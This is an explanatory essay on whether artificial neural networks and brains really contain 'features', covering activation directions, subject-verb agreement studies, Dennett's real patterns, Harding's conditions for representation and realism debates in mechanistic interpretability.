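# Do neural networks and brains really have features? Realism, useful models and the evidence

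## What a network contains, and what people mean by a "feature"

Neuroscientists often explain the brain's neural networks in terms of features. So do researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained artificial networks produce their outputs. "Feature" most often means a property that the network detects and uses, such as "vertical edge", "plural noun" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". But researchers who look inside a language model find unlabelled numbers, and in a brain they find cells. Realists about features hold that features nonetheless exist as parts or patterns of the system itself. Instrumentalists hold that talking about features is justified because it helps predict and control what the system does, whether or not anything inside corresponds to them. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what a network contains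 and what people mean by "feature", which varies.

### Weights, activations and directions

An artificial neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and usually puts the sum through one further step, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so a network with billions of weights uses the same ones for a question about cooking and a question about tax. Activations change with each input and last only while the network processes it. All the activations of one layer, in order, form a list of numbers called a vector.

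Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out how each layer adds to these vectors. A component called attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. Then a block of ordinary units, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. In short:

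vector after the layer = vector before it + attention's addition + the MLP's addition

Suppose a model has to predict the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". It computes the prediction from the vector at the last token, "cabinet". For the plural "keys", three words earlier, to affect the choice between "are" and "is", attention has to move information from the position of "keys" to that of "cabinet".

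A researcher can look for meaning in single units or in directions. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, and anybody can measure an activation vector along it: multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction, then add. Take a layer with only three units, whose activations on some sentence are 3, 4 and 1, and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The measurement comes to

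0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5

A researcher who has seen this value come out high for sentences with plural subjects and low for sentences with singular ones might label the direction "plural subject". That label is a hypothesis about what the direction represents, while the value of 5 is calculated directly from the activations. The same three activations give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 along (0.8, −0.6, 0), and there are infinitely many other directions, most of them of no interest.

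The weights in later layers determine whether the network also computes the 5 that the researcher calculated. If the next layer contains a unit whose weights on these three activations are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, that unit computes the same sum. If nothing later in the network responds to changes along the direction, the 5 is only a result of the researcher's calculation.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why single units are often not the natural place to start. One could scramble the vectors that stand for words with a fixed linear transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that read those vectors, and have a model that behaves identically although every number in the vectors has changed. No position in such a vector is therefore special. Positions do matter inside an MLP, because each unit's value goes through its own nonlinear step, and some units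 there respond to one recognisable thing. Many others respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to suspect superposition, the storage of more features than there are units.

### Neurons, and where the parallel stops

Much of this has a counterpart in the brain. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the combined input is strong enough, it fires a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which is why *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, a review of the biology and of devices that imitate it, treats them as units of memory. A synapse's strength is therefore roughly like a weight, and a neuron's firing rate, its spikes per second, is roughly like an activation. The rates of many neurons form a vector, and a researcher can use the same sum to measure that vector along a direction.

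In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. They matched the spikes to each word and compared firing across nine broad categories of meaning, including food, animals and actions. Forty-eight of the neurons were selective for at least one category. The recordings cover a tiny fraction of the human brain's neurons, whose total is itself uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that it is somewhere between 61 and 99 billion. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a language model can read every activation in it.

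Artificial networks and brains also differ in their parts. A weight is a fixed multiplier, but in spiking networks, which imitate brains more closely, a synapse changes the probability that a spike gets through, as *Synaptic facilitation and learning of multiplexed neural signals* explains. An artificial unit adds up its inputs once, while a real neuron has branches, called dendrites, that do a lot of calculation before anything reaches the cell body. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) reports that an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of a single cortical pyramidal neuron, a common type of brain cell. When the modellers removed the nonlinear effect of one kind of receptor, one layer was enough.

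For the question of features, the most important difference between transformers and brains is probably where the activation vector comes from. In a transformer, the vector is exactly what the next layer receives, but for a brain, a researcher constructs it by choosing some neurons and a stretch of time and assuming that firing rates are what matters. *Predictive coding with spiking neurons and feedforward gist signaling* points to evidence that brains also encode information in the timing of spikes, which a list of rates leaves out. A claim about a direction in a brain therefore rests on one more assumption than the same claim about a transformer.

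### "The keys to the cabinet are on the table"

Psychologists and AI researchers have both relied heavily on sentences like this one. The verb, here "are", expresses what happens or what is the case. The subject, "the keys", is what the verb is about. Many verbs also take an object, which is the thing acted on. In "The key opens the door", the key is the subject and the door is the object. The longer sentence has no object, since "cabinet" and "table" are both in phrases that begin with a preposition.

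A noun is a subject or an object only within a sentence. "Keys" is the subject of "The keys were lost" and the object of "She lost the keys". A network could store "plural" with the word "keys", and Elhage and colleagues list a singular–plural direction among those that researchers have found in the vectors for single words. It could not store whether "keys" is a subject in the same way, because that depends on the sentence. Looking for "plural subject" in a network is therefore quite different from looking for "plural noun".

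English present-tense verbs change form with the subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet are" to show why this is hard for a system that takes in words one after another. The noun nearest the verb is "cabinet", which is singular, so a system that copied the nearest noun's number would output "is". Linguists call such a noun an attractor. Any number of words can also separate the subject from its verb. Choosing "are" therefore seems to require knowing which noun is the subject.

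People make mistakes in subject-verb agreement too. In experiments that Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller published in 1991, volunteers heard openings such as "The key to the cabinets" or "The keys to the cabinet" and had to repeat and complete them. *Implicit Prosody and Cue-based Retrieval* recounts that errors were far more likely when only the second noun was plural, as in "The key to the cabinets". *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) found the same asymmetry in artificial networks trained only to predict the next word, though other patterns in the human errors did not appear.

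A network may choose the right verb form without identifying the subject. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) mentions one shortcut that could explain some of these networks' success, which is to go by the first noun in the sentence. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, that gives "are". Linzen and colleagues tested how well a network could do from nouns alone. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and it erred in 0.83% of cases from Wikipedia. A second LSTM, which received only the common nouns in order, erred in 4.2%. When an attractor was the last noun before the verb, the full network's error rate rose to around 6%, while the nouns-only network's rose to 46.4%, not much better than chance. Researchers therefore cannot tell from most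 ordinary sentences whether a network goes by the subject or by something that usually coincides with it.

### Three uses of "feature"

Someone who says that a language model "has a plural-subject feature" may be making a claim about the input, a state inside the model, or the way the model computes.

In traditional machine learning, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, features are attributes of the input data. Floor area, for example, is a feature of a house in a table of house prices. In this sense, having a plural subject is a feature of the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", whether or not a computer ever processes it.

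Interpretability researchers more often mean something internal, but they disagree about what qualifies. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count any subspace (a direction or a set of directions) as a feature, and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is therefore a feature by their definition, but to meet Barez and colleagues' definition it would also have to predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it.

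In a stricter sense, features are the working parts of the network's own procedure, like the variables in a computer program. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that people tend to give this definition when asked for one, but in practice use the word for any noticeable property that a model represents and that a researcher can manipulate with sensible results. The post could point to no definite examples of the stricter kind outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

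The same sentence about a model can be true on one of these readings and false on another. In a hypothetical network, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is high whenever the first noun is plural. For "The keys to the cabinet", the value is 5 and the model outputs "are", so the label "plural subject" looks right. But the value is also 5 for "Behind the cabinets the key", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. The network does have an internal state, and the first example does have a plural subject, but the state tracks whether the first noun is plural rather than whether the subject is.

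Or suppose the value tracks plural subjects perfectly, even in awkward sentences, but nothing later in the network responds to it and the choice of "are" depends on other numbers. A probe, a small classifier trained to read properties off activations, would still detect plural subjects from this value. But "it has a plural-subject feature" would be false as a claim about how the network computes its verb. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about a model's refusals of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer represents or computes it.

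Even when the network uses the state, the number of features may depend on how a researcher describes it. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a model that sorts pictures of red and blue cubes and eggs. One can describe a layer of the model as having two features, colour and shape, or four, one for each combination of colour and shape. Either description fits the sorting. Similarly, in a network that handles verbs, a researcher could count one feature for all plural subjects, or two, one for plural subjects followed by an attractor and one for those without.

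### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, which clears up some of this confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The vehicle is the internal state that does the encoding, and the content is what it encodes. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a transformer, the vehicle might be the value along a direction. In a brain, it might be the firing rate of one neuron or a pattern across thousands. The content in either case might be "the subject is plural".

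Interpretability papers use "feature" for both vehicle and content. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from an influential 2020 article on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues. The article says that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. Elsewhere it describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where "features" means content. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and to call the internal state its vehicle or carrier.

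These terms do not explain what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The question is harder for grammar, because "plural subject" and "plural first noun" coincide in many sentences. Under their strict definition, a state that rises and falls with plural subjects but has no effect on later processing would not count as a representation, because encoding is not its function.

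We can ask two questions about a network and a feature. Does the system have the feature, in the sense that some state inside it carries that content and affects its processing? And is it useful to describe the system as if it did? The nouns-only LSTM shows how the answers can differ. Anyone who described it as finding the subject and copying its number would have predicted its output correctly in almost 96% of cases, although it never received the prepositions and other small words that mark which noun is the subject. On sentences with an attractor just before the verb, the same description would have been wrong nearly half the time. A sceptic will say that only the second question is worth asking, since a network contains only weights and the activations they produce.

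## What philosophers count as really having a feature

The sceptic is right about what a network contains, but this doesn't show that the network has no features. A piano contains only hammers and strings, yet it can produce harmony. Millière and Buckner make this comparison in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some ability because it can also be described in plainer terms, such as "linear algebra" or "next-token prediction". The argument would work only if the critic also showed that nothing fitting the plainer description could have the ability. Otherwise it counts equally against people, whose brains contain only cells and chemicals.

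David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which a machine can be analysed, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply them to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The computational level concerns what the machine does and why, for example choosing a verb that agrees with the subject. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, which might be to find the subject and copy its grammatical number, or to copy the number of the first noun. The implementation level concerns the physical workings that carry out the procedure, and weights and activations describe a network at this level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a full trace of the network's arithmetic always exists, and even amounts to a proof that a given input produces a given output. But a reader could go through the whole trace without learning which of the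 two procedures the network follows.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He objects to a different dismissal, that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor, because he thinks it confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and on one prominent theory brains learn by predicting what the senses will deliver next. But a person working out a sum isn't thinking about survival, reproduction or predicting their senses. Likewise, training makes a model good at predicting tokens, but the procedure that training produces could be almost anything. Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks its place in the line with numbers that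 trace a helix through six dimensions, and it compares positions by rotating the helix. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it.

These replies show that a higher-level description of a network could be true, but not that any particular one is. Millière and Buckner discuss an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up answers that a large team wrote in advance. A Blockhead for grammar would be a table of every possible sentence opening, up to some length, with "is" or "are" beside each. The fact that the table contains only entries doesn't refute the claim that it finds the subject and copies its number. But the claim is false as an account of the procedure, because the table only matches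 the opening to an entry.

Millière and Buckner suggest treating this sort of lookup as the null hypothesis about language models, the assumption that evidence has to overturn. So anyone who says that a network has a plural-subject feature needs evidence about that network and an idea of what the evidence would have to show. Philosophers have argued for decades about the same problem with beliefs.

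### From beliefs to features

People predict each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. A man who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will probably take an umbrella. A neuroscientist who looks inside his head finds cells, which raises the question of whether the belief is really there. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares several philosophers' answers. The philosophers mostly agree that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour very well, but disagree about why. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, finds a counterpart to each view in research on language models.

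Jerry Fodor was the most thorough realist of the group. He held that beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. He thought the pattern in the brain is exact, though people's behaviour fits their beliefs only roughly because slips and other disturbances interfere. In Goedecke's version for AI, each concept has a direct, one-to-one representation in the model. A realist of this kind would expect to find a specific representation of "plural subject" and would attribute the model's wrong verbs to interference from elsewhere.

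Dennett's own realism is milder. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which engineers use in calculations even when the point lies in empty space, as it does for a hoop. For Dennett, beliefs are real because describing people as having them captures a pattern in their behaviour, whether or not each belief matches a structure in the brain. On the equivalent view, features are real enough if they let researchers predict and control the model.

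Richard Rorty thought that the patterns we describe when we attribute beliefs exist only for the observer. On his view, attributing beliefs is a shared practice, and its success does not show that it matches some independent fact. Goedecke similarly says that it is pointless to ask whether concepts in a model are real, since all that matters is whether they are useful. Dennett objects that Rorty cannot explain the difference between belief talk and astrology. Astrologers also share a rich practice, but they have made fortunes only by selling their predictions, not by betting on them. An interpretability researcher could apply the same test to a feature label by checking whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do on a new sentence.

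Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a description of people so much better that scientists would stop talking about beliefs. He pictured a spoken sentence as a one-dimensional projection of a brain state with four or five dimensions, and summing up an activation vector with a word is similar. The corresponding prediction for AI is that researchers will discover how models really work and stop using today's features. Dennett calls Churchland's expectation a hunch. He says a more detailed description will always predict more, but it may be so laborious that nobody has reason to switch.

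The comparison between beliefs and features is imperfect. Dennett was writing about patterns in what people say and do, but interpretability researchers can see every activation in a model as well as its outputs, so they can look for the kind of carrier Fodor believed in. They also don't have to choose one view for all features. A model might have a clear carrier for "plural noun", while "sarcasm" might be a loose label for a dozen unrelated processes.

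There is little evidence about which view researchers hold. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers by their implicit assumptions. Three treated the structures in networks as human constructions, and none treated them as existing independently. But Culcu classified the papers alone, and most of them survey or discuss machine learning in general, so the result is weak evidence about the views of people who search for features inside models.

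### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found it.

Dennett illustrates this with pictures, which he calls frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on, which makes five black bars. It also gives some dots the wrong colour at random. He shows six frames, A to F. Their noise levels are 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%, according to notes on the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008).

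A frame has 900 dots, so listing them all takes 900 bits, at one bit each. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett does not calculate how many bits this takes, but one way to identify each exception is to give its position as a number from 1 to 900, which takes 10 bits. With 1% noise there are about 9 exceptions, so the list takes about 90 bits. With 10% noise there are about 90 exceptions, and the list takes about 900 bits, the same as listing every dot.

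A better code uses short signals for common events and long ones for rare events. In the most efficient code, an event with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits on average. With 1% noise, an exception costs log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits and a dot that follows the rule costs log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. The whole frame then costs

9 × 6.64 + 891 × 0.0145 ≈ 60 + 13 = 73 bits

The same calculation for the other frames gives:

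| Noise | Frames | Exceptions (average) | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | B | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | A and C | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | E | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | F | 450 | 900 |

Stating the rule for the bars also takes bits, so with 50% noise, a description that mentions the bars is slightly longer than the plain list. The same program produced frame F and the other frames, but Dennett is reluctant to say that F contains a bar code that nobody can see, because he thinks a pattern must be recognisable. On this account, real patterns can also be more or less useful, since the bars save over 800 bits in frame D and fewer than 80 in frame E.

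Dennett's second set of pictures is more relevant to features. He starts with black dots scattered most densely around five vertical lines, then repeatedly picks three dots, one above another, and gives all three the colour of the majority. After enough rounds the picture has fairly sharp black bars, though no step draws a bar and some edges are out of place on close inspection. For many purposes, "five black bars" is still the best short description of these pictures, as it was of the earlier ones. Fodor thought that beliefs were like the earlier pictures, with an exact rule at work behind the noise. Dennett and Churchland thought they were more like the later ones, and because the same short description fits both sets, finding one that fits does not settle who was right.

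Dennett also uses John Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is on or off and a single rule determines each square's next state from its eight neighbours. Some groups of squares behave like objects, such as the "glider", a shape of five squares that travels diagonally across the grid although no square moves. A player who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a hundred steps without computing each square, but the prediction will fail if the glider runs into something. With enough squares, one could build a computer that plays chess, and then predict parts of the grid by working out White's best move.

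Describing the Game of Life in terms of gliders and chess moves captures patterns that a list of squares does not make apparent, even though nothing in the game is hidden and its rule lets us predict every step perfectly. A network's weights determine its activations in much the same way, so the game is a good answer to the objection that a network is "only weights".

### Are all the patterns real?

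We can apply Dennett's test to the LSTM that received only the common nouns in a sentence. Suppose we have 1,000 sentences, half with singular verbs and half with plural ones, so that listing the network's choices takes 1,000 bits. If we describe the network as copying the subject's number, and this is wrong 4.2% of the time, as in the original experiment, correcting the errors takes about 251 bits. "It copies the subject's number" therefore counts as a real pattern in the outputs, even for this network. For 1,000 sentences with an attractor just before the verb, where the error rate was 46.4%, the corrections take about 996 bits, and the pattern almost disappears.

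Some other description, based only on the order of the nouns, might fit the same choices better and also hold for sentences with attractors. Dennett would then count both patterns as real. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a frame. Jones uses the simple bar code and allows for a lot of noise. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones calls noise, and expects errors only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real, but Jones replies that he makes just as much money with far less calculation. Dennett even allows that two interpretations of one person's beliefs could be equally good overall but disagree on something as serious as whether she will kill herself. He argues that there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

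One might try to avoid this by accepting only the shortest description. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (Gładziejewski, 2025) explains a standard way to do so, the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total when its length is added to the length of the corrections it needs. The paper's example is the string 0110111001101110. Counting only the digits to be repeated, "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Listing the string takes 16. Both repeating models pass Dennett's test, but the second is better under the principle.

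But "repeat 01101110 twice" gets every digit right and takes only 8 bits. The principle picks the best of the models somebody has proposed, and there may be a better one that nobody has thought of. (The totals also leave out the cost of saying where the wrong digits are, which the bar-code calculation included.)

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test of reality. A pattern has to support predictions about cases nobody has observed yet, and there must be no simpler real pattern from which a physically possible device could make the same predictions. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this test allows at most one real pattern in each set of data, and that there is no good reason for this limit. Oceanographers regard several patterns in measurements of sea level as real, although some fit the data much more closely than others. The earth's rotation makes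 the sea bulge at the equator, uneven gravity creates broad hills and valleys, and tides and currents add local variation.

McAllister concludes that every pattern in data is real. Any set of measurements equals any pattern you like plus a remainder, and he argues that since the world caused the measurements, something in the world must have caused both the pattern and the remainder. This seems doubtful, because we can write 5 as 1,000 minus 995, but whatever caused a thermometer to show 5 degrees need not include a cause of 1,000 degrees. Even if the conclusion were true, it would not help much with features. "Plural subject", "plural first noun" and "plural subject in a sentence with an even number of letters" would all be real patterns in a network's activity, and a researcher would still want to know which one affects the verb.

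McAllister has a better argument against relying on description length alone. If one pattern in the data has a definite cause and another is a coincidence, changing the other influences on the data could add enough noise to make the coincidence give the shorter description. So the length of a description cannot by itself show what produced the data.

Goedecke shows how a pattern can come from the tool that finds it. He does not read German well enough to recognise verbs. A mind-reader who knew German could still find a pattern for "German verb" in his brain by combining his responses to all the letter sequences that happen to spell one, but the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. This suggests a correction to Dennett's test when we apply it to what is inside a system. The length of the description should include whatever the observer had to know to find the pattern. Goedecke guards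 against the problem by trusting a pattern only if strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

### Brains: does neural activity have content?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists accept that the brain has internal states that matter, but doubt that those states have content in the way that a sentence or a map does. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a deflationary account in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014). She argues that a computational theory of the brain describes a mathematical function and the physical states that compute it. According to Marr's theory of early vision, for example, certain cells compute how sharply the light changes from point to point in an image. This would be just as true if the cells were in some other creature or machine. Egan calls the claim that the cells represent the edges of objects a gloss. It helps explain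 how the cells enable an animal to see, since sudden changes in light usually come from edges, but it is not part of the theory itself.

Egan is therefore a realist about vehicles and closer to an instrumentalist about content. If the next layer of a network computes the sum along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), that sum is a fact about the network. "Plural subject" is a gloss we add to understand how the network chooses the correct verb forms. In an environment where the subject was always the first noun, "plural first noun" might work equally well, and on Egan's account we need not suppose that either gloss is the state's true content.

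Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, raises a more basic objection in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes a property when its firing varies with that property in an experiment. But that relation usually depends on experimental conditions that can't be recovered from the firing. A cone cell in the eye responds more to some wavelengths of light than to others, so if an experimenter keeps the brightness fixed, the cell's response is a good guide to the wavelength. Outside the experiment, brightness also varies, and a dim light of one wavelength can produce the same response as a bright light of another. The experimenter could infer the wavelength only because he already knew the brightness, which the rest of the brain does not get from the cell.

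Brette also argues that spikes are events rather than messages to be read. They happen at particular moments and affect other neurons, which in turn affect the first ones. He concludes that coding is the wrong basis for a theory of the brain. That conclusion is stronger than his point about experiments requires. A neuroscientist could respond to that point by varying the conditions more widely and studying groups of neurons, since comparing several kinds of cone helps separate wavelength from brightness. Brette's warning about experiments also applies to language models. If a researcher labels a direction "plural subject" after testing only short sentences that begin with the subject, the label depends on that choice of sentences.

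Philosophers disagree in a similar way about theories that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Gładziejewski takes these theories to describe computations that neurons actually carry out. He acknowledges influential alternative views, on which the mathematics is a useful model of the brain but need not match anything neurons compute.

### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions for representation that researchers can test in a language model. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

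We can measure how much information there is. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard definition of mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the internal state R, in bits, and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the property z. Suppose a state is high for half of all sentences and low for the other half, so H(R) is 1 bit, and that it matches the subject's grammatical number 90% of the time for both singular and plural subjects. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, the same as the number of bits needed per dot in the frame with 10% noise, so the state carries 0.531 bits of information about whether the subject is plural. In practice, a state meets the condition only if it carries enough information for a researcher to train a successful probe on it.

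To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher removes it from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at choosing verbs. This rules out states that a probe can read but that don't affect the output.

The least obvious condition is that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Smoke carries information about fire but is never mistaken about it. On one influential definition, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that a theory of representation built directly on this definition would leave no room for error. Under Harding's condition, researchers can produce errors. For example, they might replace the relevant activations for "The key to the cabinet" with those from "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then continues with "are", it is treating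 a singular subject as plural, and the state has misrepresented the sentence.

A state that passes all three tests is a real part of the model's workings. These tests are less demanding than Fodor's standard for beliefs, since the state may be spread over thousands of units and need not resemble a sentence. They are still stricter than Dennett's standard, because a useful description of the outputs would not be enough.

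A state could pass all three tests and still be mislabelled. On ordinary sentences, a state that tracks whether the first noun is plural could pass as a representation of "plural subject". Removing the information would make the model's verb agreement worse, and copying it from one sentence to another would produce the wrong verb. Researchers would discover the mistake only with sentences such as "Behind the cabinets the key", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

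Yetman's own conditions deal with this case somewhat better. They require that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, though they do not include misrepresentation. A state that tracks first nouns does not enable the model to match verbs to subjects robustly, because moving a phrase to the front is enough to cause mistakes. Robust behaviour does not have to be successful. Someone who always holds a city map upside down will get lost every time, but it is still a map of the city. Similarly, a network that reliably gave plural subjects singular verbs could still represent them as plural.

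### Would success be a miracle without features?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism about features with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which they use twice. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. For example, physicists use theories about electrons to predict new phenomena, and the simplest explanation for this success is that electrons exist and behave much as the theories say.

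Some philosophers argue for two reasons that we should be realists about features, in the sense of the variables in a network's computation. First, a well-trained network makes accurate predictions about data it has never encountered. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing inside the network corresponded to structure in the world, so its internal states probably do correspond to such structure. Second, suppose a researcher's explanation of a network predicts the activations at every layer, and the states it mentions pass Harding's tests. It would be another extraordinary coincidence if the explanation were completely wrong.

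This test is stricter than predicting outputs because an explanation must predict every layer. An explanation of the grammar Blockhead that mentioned subjects could get every verb right, but it would fail this test because its steps wouldn't match what happens inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that not all published explanations do well layer by layer, but they suggest that an account of a small network trained to do modular arithmetic might.

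Bas van Fraassen's reply to Putnam also applies to networks. He argued that the success of science is no miracle, because scientists discard the theories that fail. Training automatically does the same to weights. This explains why a trained network performs well on its training data, but it less easily explains why the network performs well on new sentences. The network must be exploiting some regularity, though it need not be the one we have in mind. The nouns-only LSTM, for example, did well because nouns alone are usually a good guide.

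Applied to researchers' explanations, the argument depends on how many wrong explanations could pass the same tests. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations of a network's behaviour, one of them is right, and each wrong one has a 1% chance of passing. About ten wrong explanations will pass along with the right one, so an explanation that passes has about a one in eleven chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but researchers search through very large numbers of directions and possible labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, but researchers have proved that several different interpretations fit some small networks.

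The standard reply to Putnam is that many successful theories were false. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Other scientists thought this absurd, but an experiment found the spot. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic substance that filled all of space. Physicists no longer think this substance exists. If a theory can make such a successful prediction while being wrong about what exists, then success with features may not show that features exist either. The general argument, called the pessimistic meta-induction, is that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too.

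Culcu describes the best-known answer, John Worrall's. Worrall distinguished a theory's mathematical structure, which often survives when scientists replace the theory, from its claims about what exists, which often do not. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations after they gave up the ether. A similar realist about features would put little trust in their labels. Researchers might discover that a state they called "plural subject" actually tracks first nouns, or some property that has no name. They would have to give up the label, but they could keep what they had learned about which activations raise the state's value and how that value affects the choice between "is" and "are". This view is close to that of Egan, who also treats the mathematics as the theory and the content as a gloss.

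## Why a description can predict well when no part of the system matches it

Fresnel's equations worked even though the ether does not exist. A description of a computer program can also work when nothing in the program matches it, and we can check this by looking inside. Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett reported that nothing in the program's many levels of explicit representation meant "I should get my queen out early".

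### How a program can favour its queen

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) works out what could have been going on inside the program. He first points out that reading the code is not enough, since a program also builds representations while it runs. Suppose a rule makes the program, in certain circumstances, adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. The rule doesn't mention the queen, but if those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will create an explicit goal of bringing out the queen. Similarly, a neural network's activations may represent things that its weights do not.

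Cummins is more interested in programs that never create such a goal. One of his imaginary programs considers moves by its least valuable pieces first, and turns to the queen only if it finds nothing good enough. Its method of scoring moves suits later parts of the game and rewards aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the other pieces' moves and reaches the queen too soon. Another program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Strong opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins compares this program to directions to his house that mention only turns and a parked car. The directions don't contain his address, and they work only as long as the car stays where it is.

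In ordinary games against good players, the designer's remark would predict how all of these programs play fairly well. In unusual games, the programs would play differently. In a game without queens, the program with the rule about its highest-rated piece would bring out a rook. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics might leave its queen on its starting square.

### Explicit and tacit representation

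Dennett gives terms for these differences in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), and Spitzer explains the terms in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An explicit representation is a physical item in the system that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is know-how that the system has because of the way it works and can use without consulting anything.

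Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question "2 + 2", the answer "4" and some interim results. But it does not store the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 or look up the rules of addition. Engineers designed its circuits to conform to those rules. Spitzer contrasts it with a calculator that finds its answers in a stored table, where each entry would be an explicit representation. As long as the table has an entry for every sum we try, we can't tell the two calculators apart by pressing the keys.

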